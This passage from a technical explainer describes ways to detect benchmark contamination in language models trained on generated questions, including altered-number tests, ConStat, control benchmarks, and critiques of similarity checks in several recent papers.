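A developer can also change existing questions instead of writing new ones. *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) changed the numbers in the problem about Janet's ducks, whose original answer is 18. In the new version, the ducks lay 20 eggs, and Janet eats five, bakes with six and sells the rest at $3 each. The answer is now (20 − 5 − 6) × 3 = 27, so a model can't get it right by remembering 18.

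*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes an early test of this kind, using 20 MATH problems that Google's model Minerva had solved. Researchers changed the wording or the numbers by hand. Minerva was not clearly more accurate on the originals than on the changed versions, but 20 problems are too few to detect a moderate effect.

*GSM-PLUS* has eight altered versions of each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. It includes results for MetaMath, a student model trained on GPT-3.5's variations of GSM8K and MATH questions. The smallest MetaMath model scored 66.72% on GSM8K and 44.35% on the altered questions, while its base model, Llama 2 7B, scored 13.42% and 8.12%. MetaMath seems more dependent on the original questions than its base model if the drop is measured in percentage points (22.4 against 5.3), but less dependent if it is measured as a share of the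 original score (34% against 39%).

The type of change matters more than the average loss. For most models, rewording the question or replacing its numbers barely affected the score. The large losses came from changes like adding a step, inserting irrelevant facts or deleting a necessary one. Most of the open models failed nearly all the questions with a missing fact, because they invented an answer instead of pointing out the omission. This weakness has little to do with memorising GSM8K.

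A fall in the score after simple rewording isn't clear evidence of memorisation either. *RePro* (2026) reports results on rewritten MATH problems with formally checked answers. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level and 10.5 on the third, while other models improved, often because the new version stated the conditions more clearly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail the original question and then solve a paraphrase of it, which memorisation can't explain. Small changes in wording can raise or lower scores, so some differences will appear even in a model that has never seen the benchmark.

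Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) first allowed models 320 tokens per answer on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0%. With 768 tokens it scored 93.0%, because its answers were no longer cut off. If a rewording makes a model write longer answers, a tight limit can create a gap between its scores on the original and reworded questions.

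### Reference models and ConStat

Rewording can make a whole benchmark harder. Xiao and Cheng found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. Without a comparison, every one of those models would look contaminated. Other models can indicate how large a fall to expect. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, in *ConStat*, turn this idea into a statistical test:

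1. Choose a comparison set, which can be a reworded version of the benchmark, new questions in the same style or a different benchmark.
2. Test a range of reference models on both the benchmark and the comparison set.
3. Fit a smooth curve H that gives the expected benchmark score for any score on the comparison set.
4. Test the student on both, and compute δ = S − H(C), where S is its benchmark score and C its score on the comparison set.
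5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions, to find out how uncertain δ is.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set. Reference models at that level score about 37% on the benchmark, but this model scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. The same calculation could be applied to the phi-1 results. StarCoder and phi-1 had almost the same score on the new problems, but phi-1 scored 17 points higher on HumanEval. However, seven models are too few to fit a reliable curve, and three of them are versions of phi-1.

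Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models deliberately trained on half of a benchmark. With new questions as the comparison set, it detected 98.4% of them, and its estimates closely followed the true difference between the two halves. With reworded questions, it detected 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. On GSM8K with reworded questions, it missed exactly the models that had trained on paraphrases or seen the test items only once.

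The method measures contamination relative to the reference models, so it can't detect leakage that they all share. Dekoninck and colleagues checked each of their 20 reference models against the others and excluded Mistral 7B, whose GSM8K score was about 8 points too high. They also warn that questions written by a model are probably easier for that model. A student trained on the same generator's output may also find them easier, which would lower δ and hide contamination. The comparison questions should therefore come from a different generator or from people.

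### When the student trained on paraphrases

Comparing scores on original and reworded questions works best when a student has memorised the original wording. A student trained on generated questions may never have seen that wording. If its training data contains a paraphrase of Janet's problem, the student has seen the problem but neither the original wording nor the developer's new paraphrase. It should do equally well on both, however much leakage has raised its score.

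In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that helps test this. They leaked 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions to a model during fine-tuning and held back the other 659. One version trained on the original wording, and another on paraphrases that kept all the numbers and answers. A clean model, trained on 660 questions from GSM8K's training split, served as the reference. Each model then answered every question 50 times in its original wording.

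The team measured how far each model's success rate on a question was from the clean model's. They averaged these differences in groups, so that questions the clean model always failed would not dominate. For Llama 2, the average difference was 0.326 after training on the original wording and 0.255 after training on paraphrases. For Gemma it was 0.315 and 0.221, and for Pythia 0.213 and 0.191. Training on paraphrases changed the results on the original wording about 70% to 90% as much as training on the exact questions did.

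These figures count rises and falls alike and include the held-back questions, so they don't measure gains in accuracy. When Llama 2 was trained on the original wording, nearly all of the change was upward. The same is probably true for paraphrases. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that models that handle images and text scored higher on the original questions after training on paraphrases.

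Xiao and Cheng's results confirm that the reworded test fails in this situation. They analysed eight models trained on paraphrased test sets. After allowing for the base models' own gap, these models scored 9.1 points lower on the originals than on the paraphrases, so a test that looks for higher scores on the originals flagged none of them. When Xiao and Cheng compared the paraphrases with newly written questions instead, the gap was 33.4 points.

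Even a student model trained on the original wording can pass. Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 GSM8K questions into the training data of four small models and trained each model four times. They measured how much better the models scored on the leaked questions than on unleaked ones, first using the leaked wording and then using paraphrases that were not in the training data.

| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Gap that a reworded test finds |
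|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, about three-quarters of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A gap of 6 points between the original and paraphrased scores could therefore accompany a gain of 25 points. The models were small and the leak was concentrated, so the proportion may differ for a large model with a few scattered duplicates.

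Checks on multiple-choice scores should reword the options as well as the question stem. When Opoku and Banahene leaked questions and correct answers from ARC-Challenge to StableLM, its accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked wording and by 51 points on questions with a reworded stem. The reworded questions kept the same options, so the model could still recognise the correct one. Rewording the options as well reduced the gain to 24 points.

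A small gap can also come from testing too few questions. With 200 questions, Opoku and Banahene's basic interval would detect a 10-point gap almost every time, but a 5-point gap only about half the time on GSM8K. They also wrote private questions and reworded them to measure the gap that rewording causes when no model can have seen either version. Requiring the result to exceed that gap prevents false accusations, but with 60 private questions for GSM8K, their full rule would detect a 10-point gap just 5% of the time.

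Averages can hide changes that cancel out, so comparing results question by question is better. Hou and colleagues tested a method for suppressing memorised answers. It brought Llama 2's average to within about 2 points of the clean model's, but the success rates on individual questions were still off by an average of 19 points, some too high and others too low.

For a student model trained on generated questions, changing the numbers in a benchmark question is more informative than rewording it, because a memorised answer will no longer be correct. Changing the numbers doesn't reveal a memorised method, as with the age puzzles about Emil and Diane. Detecting that requires questions that have to be solved in a different way.

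### Choosing a control benchmark

New questions in the benchmark's style can still be too close to it, as the unduplicated MuSR mysteries were. A developer needs a control benchmark from another source to find out whether a gain extends beyond that style.

The control has to measure the same ability in a similar format. Dekoninck and colleagues used MathQA as a control for GSM8K, since both contain arithmetic word problems. Phi-2's GSM8K score was 36 points higher than its MathQA score predicted, and Phi-3-mini's was 16 points higher. But GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while their MathQA test required it to choose an option with a single token. They suspect that this explains the gap, because the Phi models are small and trained to reason in steps. When the control was a set of new questions in GSM8K's format, neither model's GSM8K score was significantly higher than predicted.

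The student's starting score should be well below 100%. It should also be well above chance, unlike the starting score on MuSR's control. Guessing also shrinks gains. On a four-option test, learning to solve another 10% of the questions raises the score by only 7.5 points.

The control also needs enough questions. Suppose the student scores around 50%, and we want an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level. If we treat the scores before and after training as independent, the smallest gain we can reliably detect on n questions is about

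2.8 × √(0.5/n).

This is about 15 points for HumanEval's 164 tasks and 5 points for a test the size of GSM8K. Comparing the same questions before and after training usually reduces the figure, but a control with 100 or 200 questions still won't reveal small gains.

The training data also needs to be searched for duplicates of the control, because a duplicate of an MBPP task, for example, may also restate a HumanEval task. This is less likely if the control comes from a different source and was written by different people.

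Finally, the developer should check that training can raise the control score, for example by training another student on clean practice questions for the same ability. If that student's control score doesn't rise either, the original student's flat score is not evidence of shallow generalisation. It's best to choose the control before seeing any scores, since with several candidates, one will probably produce the preferred result by chance.

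| Test | Question it answers | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Prune and retrain | How much did the removed questions add to the score? | Pruning also removes ordinary practice, and it leaves any duplicates that the search missed |
| Similar and non-similar items | Is the student unusually good at items with close matches in training? | Similar items are easier for every model |
| Newly written questions | Can the student solve questions that nobody could have leaked? | The new questions may differ in difficulty or scoring |
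| Contests held after training | Can the student solve recent problems of the same kind? | Contests are small and vary in difficulty, and the generator may be newer than the contest |
| Reworded questions | Does the score depend on the exact wording? | A student trained on paraphrases passes |
| Questions with new numbers | Is the student recalling answers? | A memorised method still works, and the new numbers may be harder |
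| ConStat | Is the score higher than other models' results predict? | The reference models may share the contamination |
| Control benchmark | Does the gain extend beyond this source of questions? | The control may use another format, or be too hard or too small to register a gain |

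## Reading a published contamination check

Papers that train on generated questions often cover contamination in a paragraph or a short appendix, where they report one similarity figure and conclude that nothing leaked. Whether that figure supports the conclusion depends on which texts the developers embedded, which set they averaged over and whether they had already removed the closest matches.

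Four papers illustrate the range. *LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Sutanto, Santoso and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3.1 8B to write 1,024 science questions in the style of ARC-Easy and 1,024 in the style of ARC-Challenge, then trained a small model on them. Yu and colleagues generated competition-style maths problems. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions by looking up facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as Wikidata. *ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) did no training and instead gave a model solved examples from a large collection while it was reasoning. If that collection contained a test question, the model would be given the solution to it.

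| Check | Embedding model | Text compared | Nearest match found for each | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutanto and colleagues | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | question without options | generated question | mean of 0.590 on ARC-Easy |
| Yu and colleagues | all-mpnet-base-v2 | problem | test item | means in a chart, beside two other training sets |
| Sun and colleagues | BGE-M3 | question | test item | every value below 0.85 |
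| Singh and colleagues | E5-Large | question, with and without solution | test item | maximum of 0.898 after a cut at 0.90 |

The figures come from four embedding models, so 0.590 in the first row isn't evidence of cleaner data than 0.898 in the last.

### Averages beside a reference

The generated questions had an average maximum similarity of 0.590 to the ARC-Easy test questions, compared with 0.581 for the human-written training split. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 0.539 and 0.534. Sutanto and colleagues conclude that the generated questions are new.

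They averaged over the generated questions, not the test items, so a difference in size between the two training sets doesn't distort the comparison.

But the average is too coarse to show a small number of duplicates. Suppose 26 of the 1,024 generated questions had a similarity of 0.93 to a test question and the rest matched the training split's average. The overall average would be

0.581 + 26 × (0.93 − 0.581) / 1,024 ≈ 0.590,

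which is the published value. A slight difference in topic could produce the same value with no duplicates at all.

Sutanto and colleagues also report the highest similarity between a generated question and a test question, about 0.93 on one test and 0.88 on the other. An exact copy would score 1, so the generated set contains none, but it could still contain reworded test questions, and the paper shows none of the closest pairs. Some questions in the human-written training split have a similarity near 1 to test questions. The generated set looks clean by comparison, but only against a reference level that includes near-duplicates.

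The training method leaves a larger gap in the check. The student learned from the probabilities that Llama assigned to each answer option, which raised its ARC-Easy score from 61.9% to 69.8%. Mansurov and colleagues used this kind of signal to transfer GPQA answers with almost no similar questions in the training data. The gain here may well have come from something else, since Llama's probabilities can correct wrong answers in the generated data, but comparing questions can't distinguish such corrections from leaked benchmark answers.

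Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence against leaked questions. A student trained on questions written for ARC-Easy scored 37.9% on MMLU, and one trained on questions written for MMLU scored 39.3%. The baseline, a student trained on five real examples per subject, scored 28.9%. The ARC-Easy questions therefore produced almost nine-tenths of the gain that the MMLU questions did, so restated MMLU items are unlikely to explain most of that gain.

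Yu and colleagues averaged over test items instead. They compared 1,000 of their generated problems with LIMO and s1K, two carefully filtered training sets of about 800 and 1,000 problems. The generated problems had the lowest average similarity on most of the tests, and the team concluded that generating them had leaked no additional information. The three sets are close enough in size for a fair comparison. However, LIMO and s1K draw on public collections of maths problems that may overlap with the tests, so an average below theirs could still be high.

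A duplicate is harder to see in such an average when the test is longer. Suppose a test item's nearest neighbour normally has a similarity of 0.60, and a reworded copy would have 0.95. One copy would raise the average by 0.35/30 ≈ 0.012 on AIME, which has 30 problems, and by 0.35/1,319 ≈ 0.0003 on GSM8K, which has 1,319. In a bar chart, the AIME difference would be easy to overlook and the GSM8K difference would be invisible.

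The check also covers only the smallest training set, which has 1,000 problems, so it doesn't show how much the larger sets overlap with the benchmark. Yu and colleagues trained other models on 32,000 problems, and in a separate experiment scores peaked at about 100,000. If their generator restates a test item once in every thousand problems, the set of 1,000 contains about one duplicate and a set of 100,000 contains about a hundred. In a later appendix, they use a different measure because, they say, maximum similarity approaches 1 in large collections of maths problems.

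The scores on AIME 2025 don't depend on the similarity check. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 4.2% to 18.3% after training on the generated problems, a gain of about four problems. This student and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which wrote the problems, were both released before the contest. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the solutions, was also first released before it. Leaked contest questions are therefore unlikely to explain the gain. Training the same student on LIMO raised its score to 14.6%, so most of the gain isn't specific to the generated problems.

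### A maximum measured after filtering

Singh and colleagues started with about 600,000 synthetic maths problems. They removed exact matches with the test questions, then any problem with a similarity above 0.90 to a test question. This left 309,609 problems. They searched these again and reported that none had a similarity above 0.898 to any question in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

The filter guarantees a result like this. Once a developer has removed every pair above 0.90, the highest remaining similarity can't exceed 0.90, whether the filter caught all of the duplicates or a tenth of them. A higher value would have meant the filter had a bug, and a lower one shows only that it worked as programmed. The filter compared questions together with their solutions, and the maximum on that measure was 0.897. The 0.898 is for questions alone, but it is also just below 0.90, so the team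 probably applied the same cutoff there.

The rest of the distribution is more informative:

| Similarity to nearest remaining problem, questions only | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.864 | 0.845 |
| 90th percentile | 0.882 | 0.872 |
| 99th percentile | 0.894 | 0.888 |
| Maximum | 0.898 | 0.891 |

Even after filtering, the average MATH-500 question has a neighbour in the training set with a similarity score only 0.036 below the cutoff. This is probably partly because E5-Large, another intfloat model, gives high scores to most pairs. Singh and colleagues add that synthetic maths collections contain many problems of each type.

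Both explanations are plausible, but they also mean that many pairs have similarities close to the 0.90 cutoff. The remaining similarities continue right up to the cutoff, whereas removing a separate group of duplicates near 1 would have left a gap below it. The pairs just below the cutoff are probably much like the pairs just above it.

The paper prints examples of both removed and kept pairs, so readers can judge the check for themselves. In one removed pair, with a similarity of 0.956, both problems show a square and a regular heptagon that share a side. One problem is to find an interior angle and the other is to find an exterior angle. In one kept pair, with a similarity of 0.898, the test problem is to expand sin⁷x into sines of multiple angles, and the other is to do the same for sin³θ. The method is the same, but the numbers differ. Xin would not count such a pair as contamination,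 but Spiesberger and colleagues probably would.

Singh and colleagues also looked at a sample of the examples that the model actually received, and none had the same final answer as its test problem. One of their own cases shows the weakness of that comparison. The test problem is

sin⁷x = a sin 7x + b sin 5x + c sin 3x + d sin x, find d,

and the answer is 35/64. The model received a problem that writes cos⁷θ as a sum of terms bᵢ cos iθ and asks for b₁² + b₂² + … + b₇². The expansion is

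cos⁷θ = (35 cos θ + 21 cos 3θ + 7 cos 5θ + cos 7θ) / 64.

The final answer is 429/1024, which doesn't match the test problem's answer of 35/64. But b₁ is 35/64, so a solution that works out the coefficients also states the test problem's answer.

As a further control, the team excluded every example whose final answer matched the test answer. Accuracy did not fall, so the gains probably don't come from copying final answers. But this filter would not have removed the cos⁷θ example.

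The audit omits AIME 2025, the test with the largest reported gain. On that test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 22.2% when it only thought for longer, 27.8% with randomly chosen examples and 35.6% with similar ones. Choosing similar examples added 7.8 points, or between two and three problems out of 30, so examples that closely resemble that many test problems could account for the difference. For SciQ, a set of science questions, the team used the test's own training split without filtering, and they acknowledge that it contains many paraphrases of test questions.

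It would also help to know how many of the about 290,000 removed problems were exact matches and how many were removed by the similarity cut, but the paper doesn't report this. In Xin's sample, most deletions were mistakes even though the threshold removed a much smaller share of the data. A similarity cut that removed close to half of a collection would almost certainly have deleted a lot of harmless material.

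### A share that rounds to zero

Counts of shared words can hide duplicates in the same way as average similarities. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 questions, five of them exact copies of different AIME problems, and the other 9,995 share no long run of words with the test. If each copy counts as 1 and every other question as 0, the average overlap per training question is

5 / 10,000 = 0.0005.

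A table with two decimal places would show 0.00. Yet the five copies cover 5 of the test's 30 questions (17%), and memorising them could raise the student's score by up to 17 points. Adding another 90,000 clean questions would cut the average to 0.00005 without making the test any less contaminated.

*CHIMERA* has 9,225 training questions, so one copied question would add only about 0.0001 to an average of this kind. The student improved by 4.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is eight or nine of the 198 questions, and by 5.3 points on AIME 2024, which is one or two of the 30 problems. To judge whether overlap could explain gains of so few questions, a reader needs to know how many test questions are affected. The published comparison of wording covers GPQA-Diamond and HLE but not the mathematics contests.

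The contest dates are more persuasive than the word counts. An August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions, and Qwen models from July 2025 wrote the solutions and served as the student. The student's score then rose from 57.3% to 67.0% on the November 2025 HMMT contest and from 80.8% to 82.7% on AIME 2026. Unless the HMMT contest reused old problems, its 9.7-point gain can't come from copied questions. The AIME gain is about half a problem, too small to add much evidence.

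### What a fuller check would report

Each type of data needs its own search, and someone has to confirm the matches from each search, so no single statistic fixes these problems. *IronLLM* at least matched the search to the data, using word runs for pretraining data and embeddings for fine-tuning data. A fully layered check would also have an LLM judge and then people review the close pairs, and would report the benchmark score with and without the affected test questions.

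Suppose a student model answers 310 of 500 test questions correctly (62%), and 20 of the questions have confirmed duplicates. If the student gets 18 of those 20 right, its score on the other 480 is 292/480, or 60.8%. Excluding the 20 questions barely changes the score, although the student did far better on them. Running the base model on the same 20 would show whether they are just easy. Excluding them doesn't remove whatever the student learned from the duplicates about the rest of the benchmark, as the MuSR experiments showed.

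A reader can judge a check properly if the developer reports the following:

1. **The embedding model and the exact text.** This includes whether answer options or solutions were part of it, and how long texts were cut.
2. **The full distribution of similarities.** A histogram or a set of percentiles is enough, with the direction of the search stated. Each benchmark and each training set needs its own.
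3. **A calibration sample.** Known duplicates and known non-duplicates, scored with the same model, show what a value such as 0.85 means.
4. **The closest pairs, printed in full.** Ten per benchmark would often tell a reader more than any average.
5. **The judge and its errors.** The report should give the definition of a duplicate in the prompt and the error rates on pairs that people labelled.
6. **The items removed.** Each filtering step needs its own count, and the distribution should come from before the filtering as well as after it.
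7. **The generator's own exposure.** Release dates help, as do attempts to make the generator reproduce test items. The same applies to any model that wrote solutions or supplied probabilities.
8. **Scores on new questions or a control benchmark.** These can reveal a problem that the search missed, and they can support a gain when the search is weak.

The first, second, fourth and sixth items take almost no extra work, because the search already produces them. Calibration and judging take some human labour. The last two can be expensive, but developers often already have part of the evidence, as with the contest results for *CHIMERA*.

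### The list applied to the knowledge-graph study

Sun and colleagues used Kimi-K2, a large open model, to write 6,588 questions from linked facts in Wikidata. They then searched for the synthetic question most similar to each test question. On WikiWebQuestions and QALD10-en, no similarity score exceeded 0.75. On GTSQA, six of the 1,622 test questions (0.37%) had a closest match scoring between 0.80 and 0.85, and no match scored higher.

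| Item | What the paper reports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model and text | BGE-M3, applied to the questions | little |
| Distribution | upper limits, and the six closest GTSQA questions | the rest of the distribution |
| Calibration | none | whether a reworded question would exceed 0.85 |
| Closest pairs | none printed | whether any of the six is a duplicate |
| Judge | none | the same |
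| Items removed | quality filters, but no similarity filter | little, if the search covered the final set |
| Generator's exposure | not tested | whether Kimi-K2 knows the older benchmarks |
| New or control questions | WebQSP, with a different knowledge graph | how new the questions are |

An upper limit on similarity that holds for every test question is stronger evidence than an average, because a single exact copy would exceed it. But the missing calibration matters more than usual here, because the generation method takes a simple question and replaces a name in it with a description that the student has to work out.

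One question in the paper is to name an airline that has Embraer 195s in its fleet. The only clue to its home airport is that the airport bears the name of Margaret Kenyatta's father. A test question might ask which airline flies that aircraft from Jomo Kenyatta International Airport. The first question contains the second plus two extra steps, so a student that can solve the first can solve the second. But their wording differs enough that their similarity score might well be below 0.85.

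The team could have checked for such cases without embeddings by comparing the facts that support each answer, which are listed for both the synthetic questions and GTSQA's test questions. The comparison would show that both airline questions rely on the facts that Kenya Airways has its hub at that airport and operates that aircraft. It would show this however the questions were worded, but people would still have to decide how much shared evidence makes a duplicate.

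The similarity check also covers only part of the training data. The final models were trained on the benchmarks' own training splits as well, and the paper reports no search of them. Sun and colleagues compared three students fine-tuned on the same number of questions. On WikiWebQuestions, the student trained only on synthetic questions answered 68.2% correctly, the one trained only on the training splits 64.5%, and the one trained on a mixture 70.1%. The check fully applies only to the student trained on synthetic questions alone, which scored 1.9 percentage points below the best.

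WebQSP is a weaker control than it seems because it and WikiWebQuestions both derive from an older collection called WebQuestions. The full model scored 77.2% on WebQSP without training on Freebase, the knowledge graph WebQSP uses. This shows that the model can use an unfamiliar knowledge graph, but not that it can handle questions from a new source. The paper also gives no WebQSP score from before fine-tuning, so the total gain is unknown.

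Some of the paper's claims hold despite these gaps. Even if all six of the closest GTSQA questions were duplicates, they could add at most 0.37 points to the score. The larger model scored 50.5% on GTSQA, 2.8 points ahead of KG-R1, the strongest competing method. Sun and colleagues retrained KG-R1 on the same data, so any leaked questions were available to both models. Leakage could have raised both scores, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.
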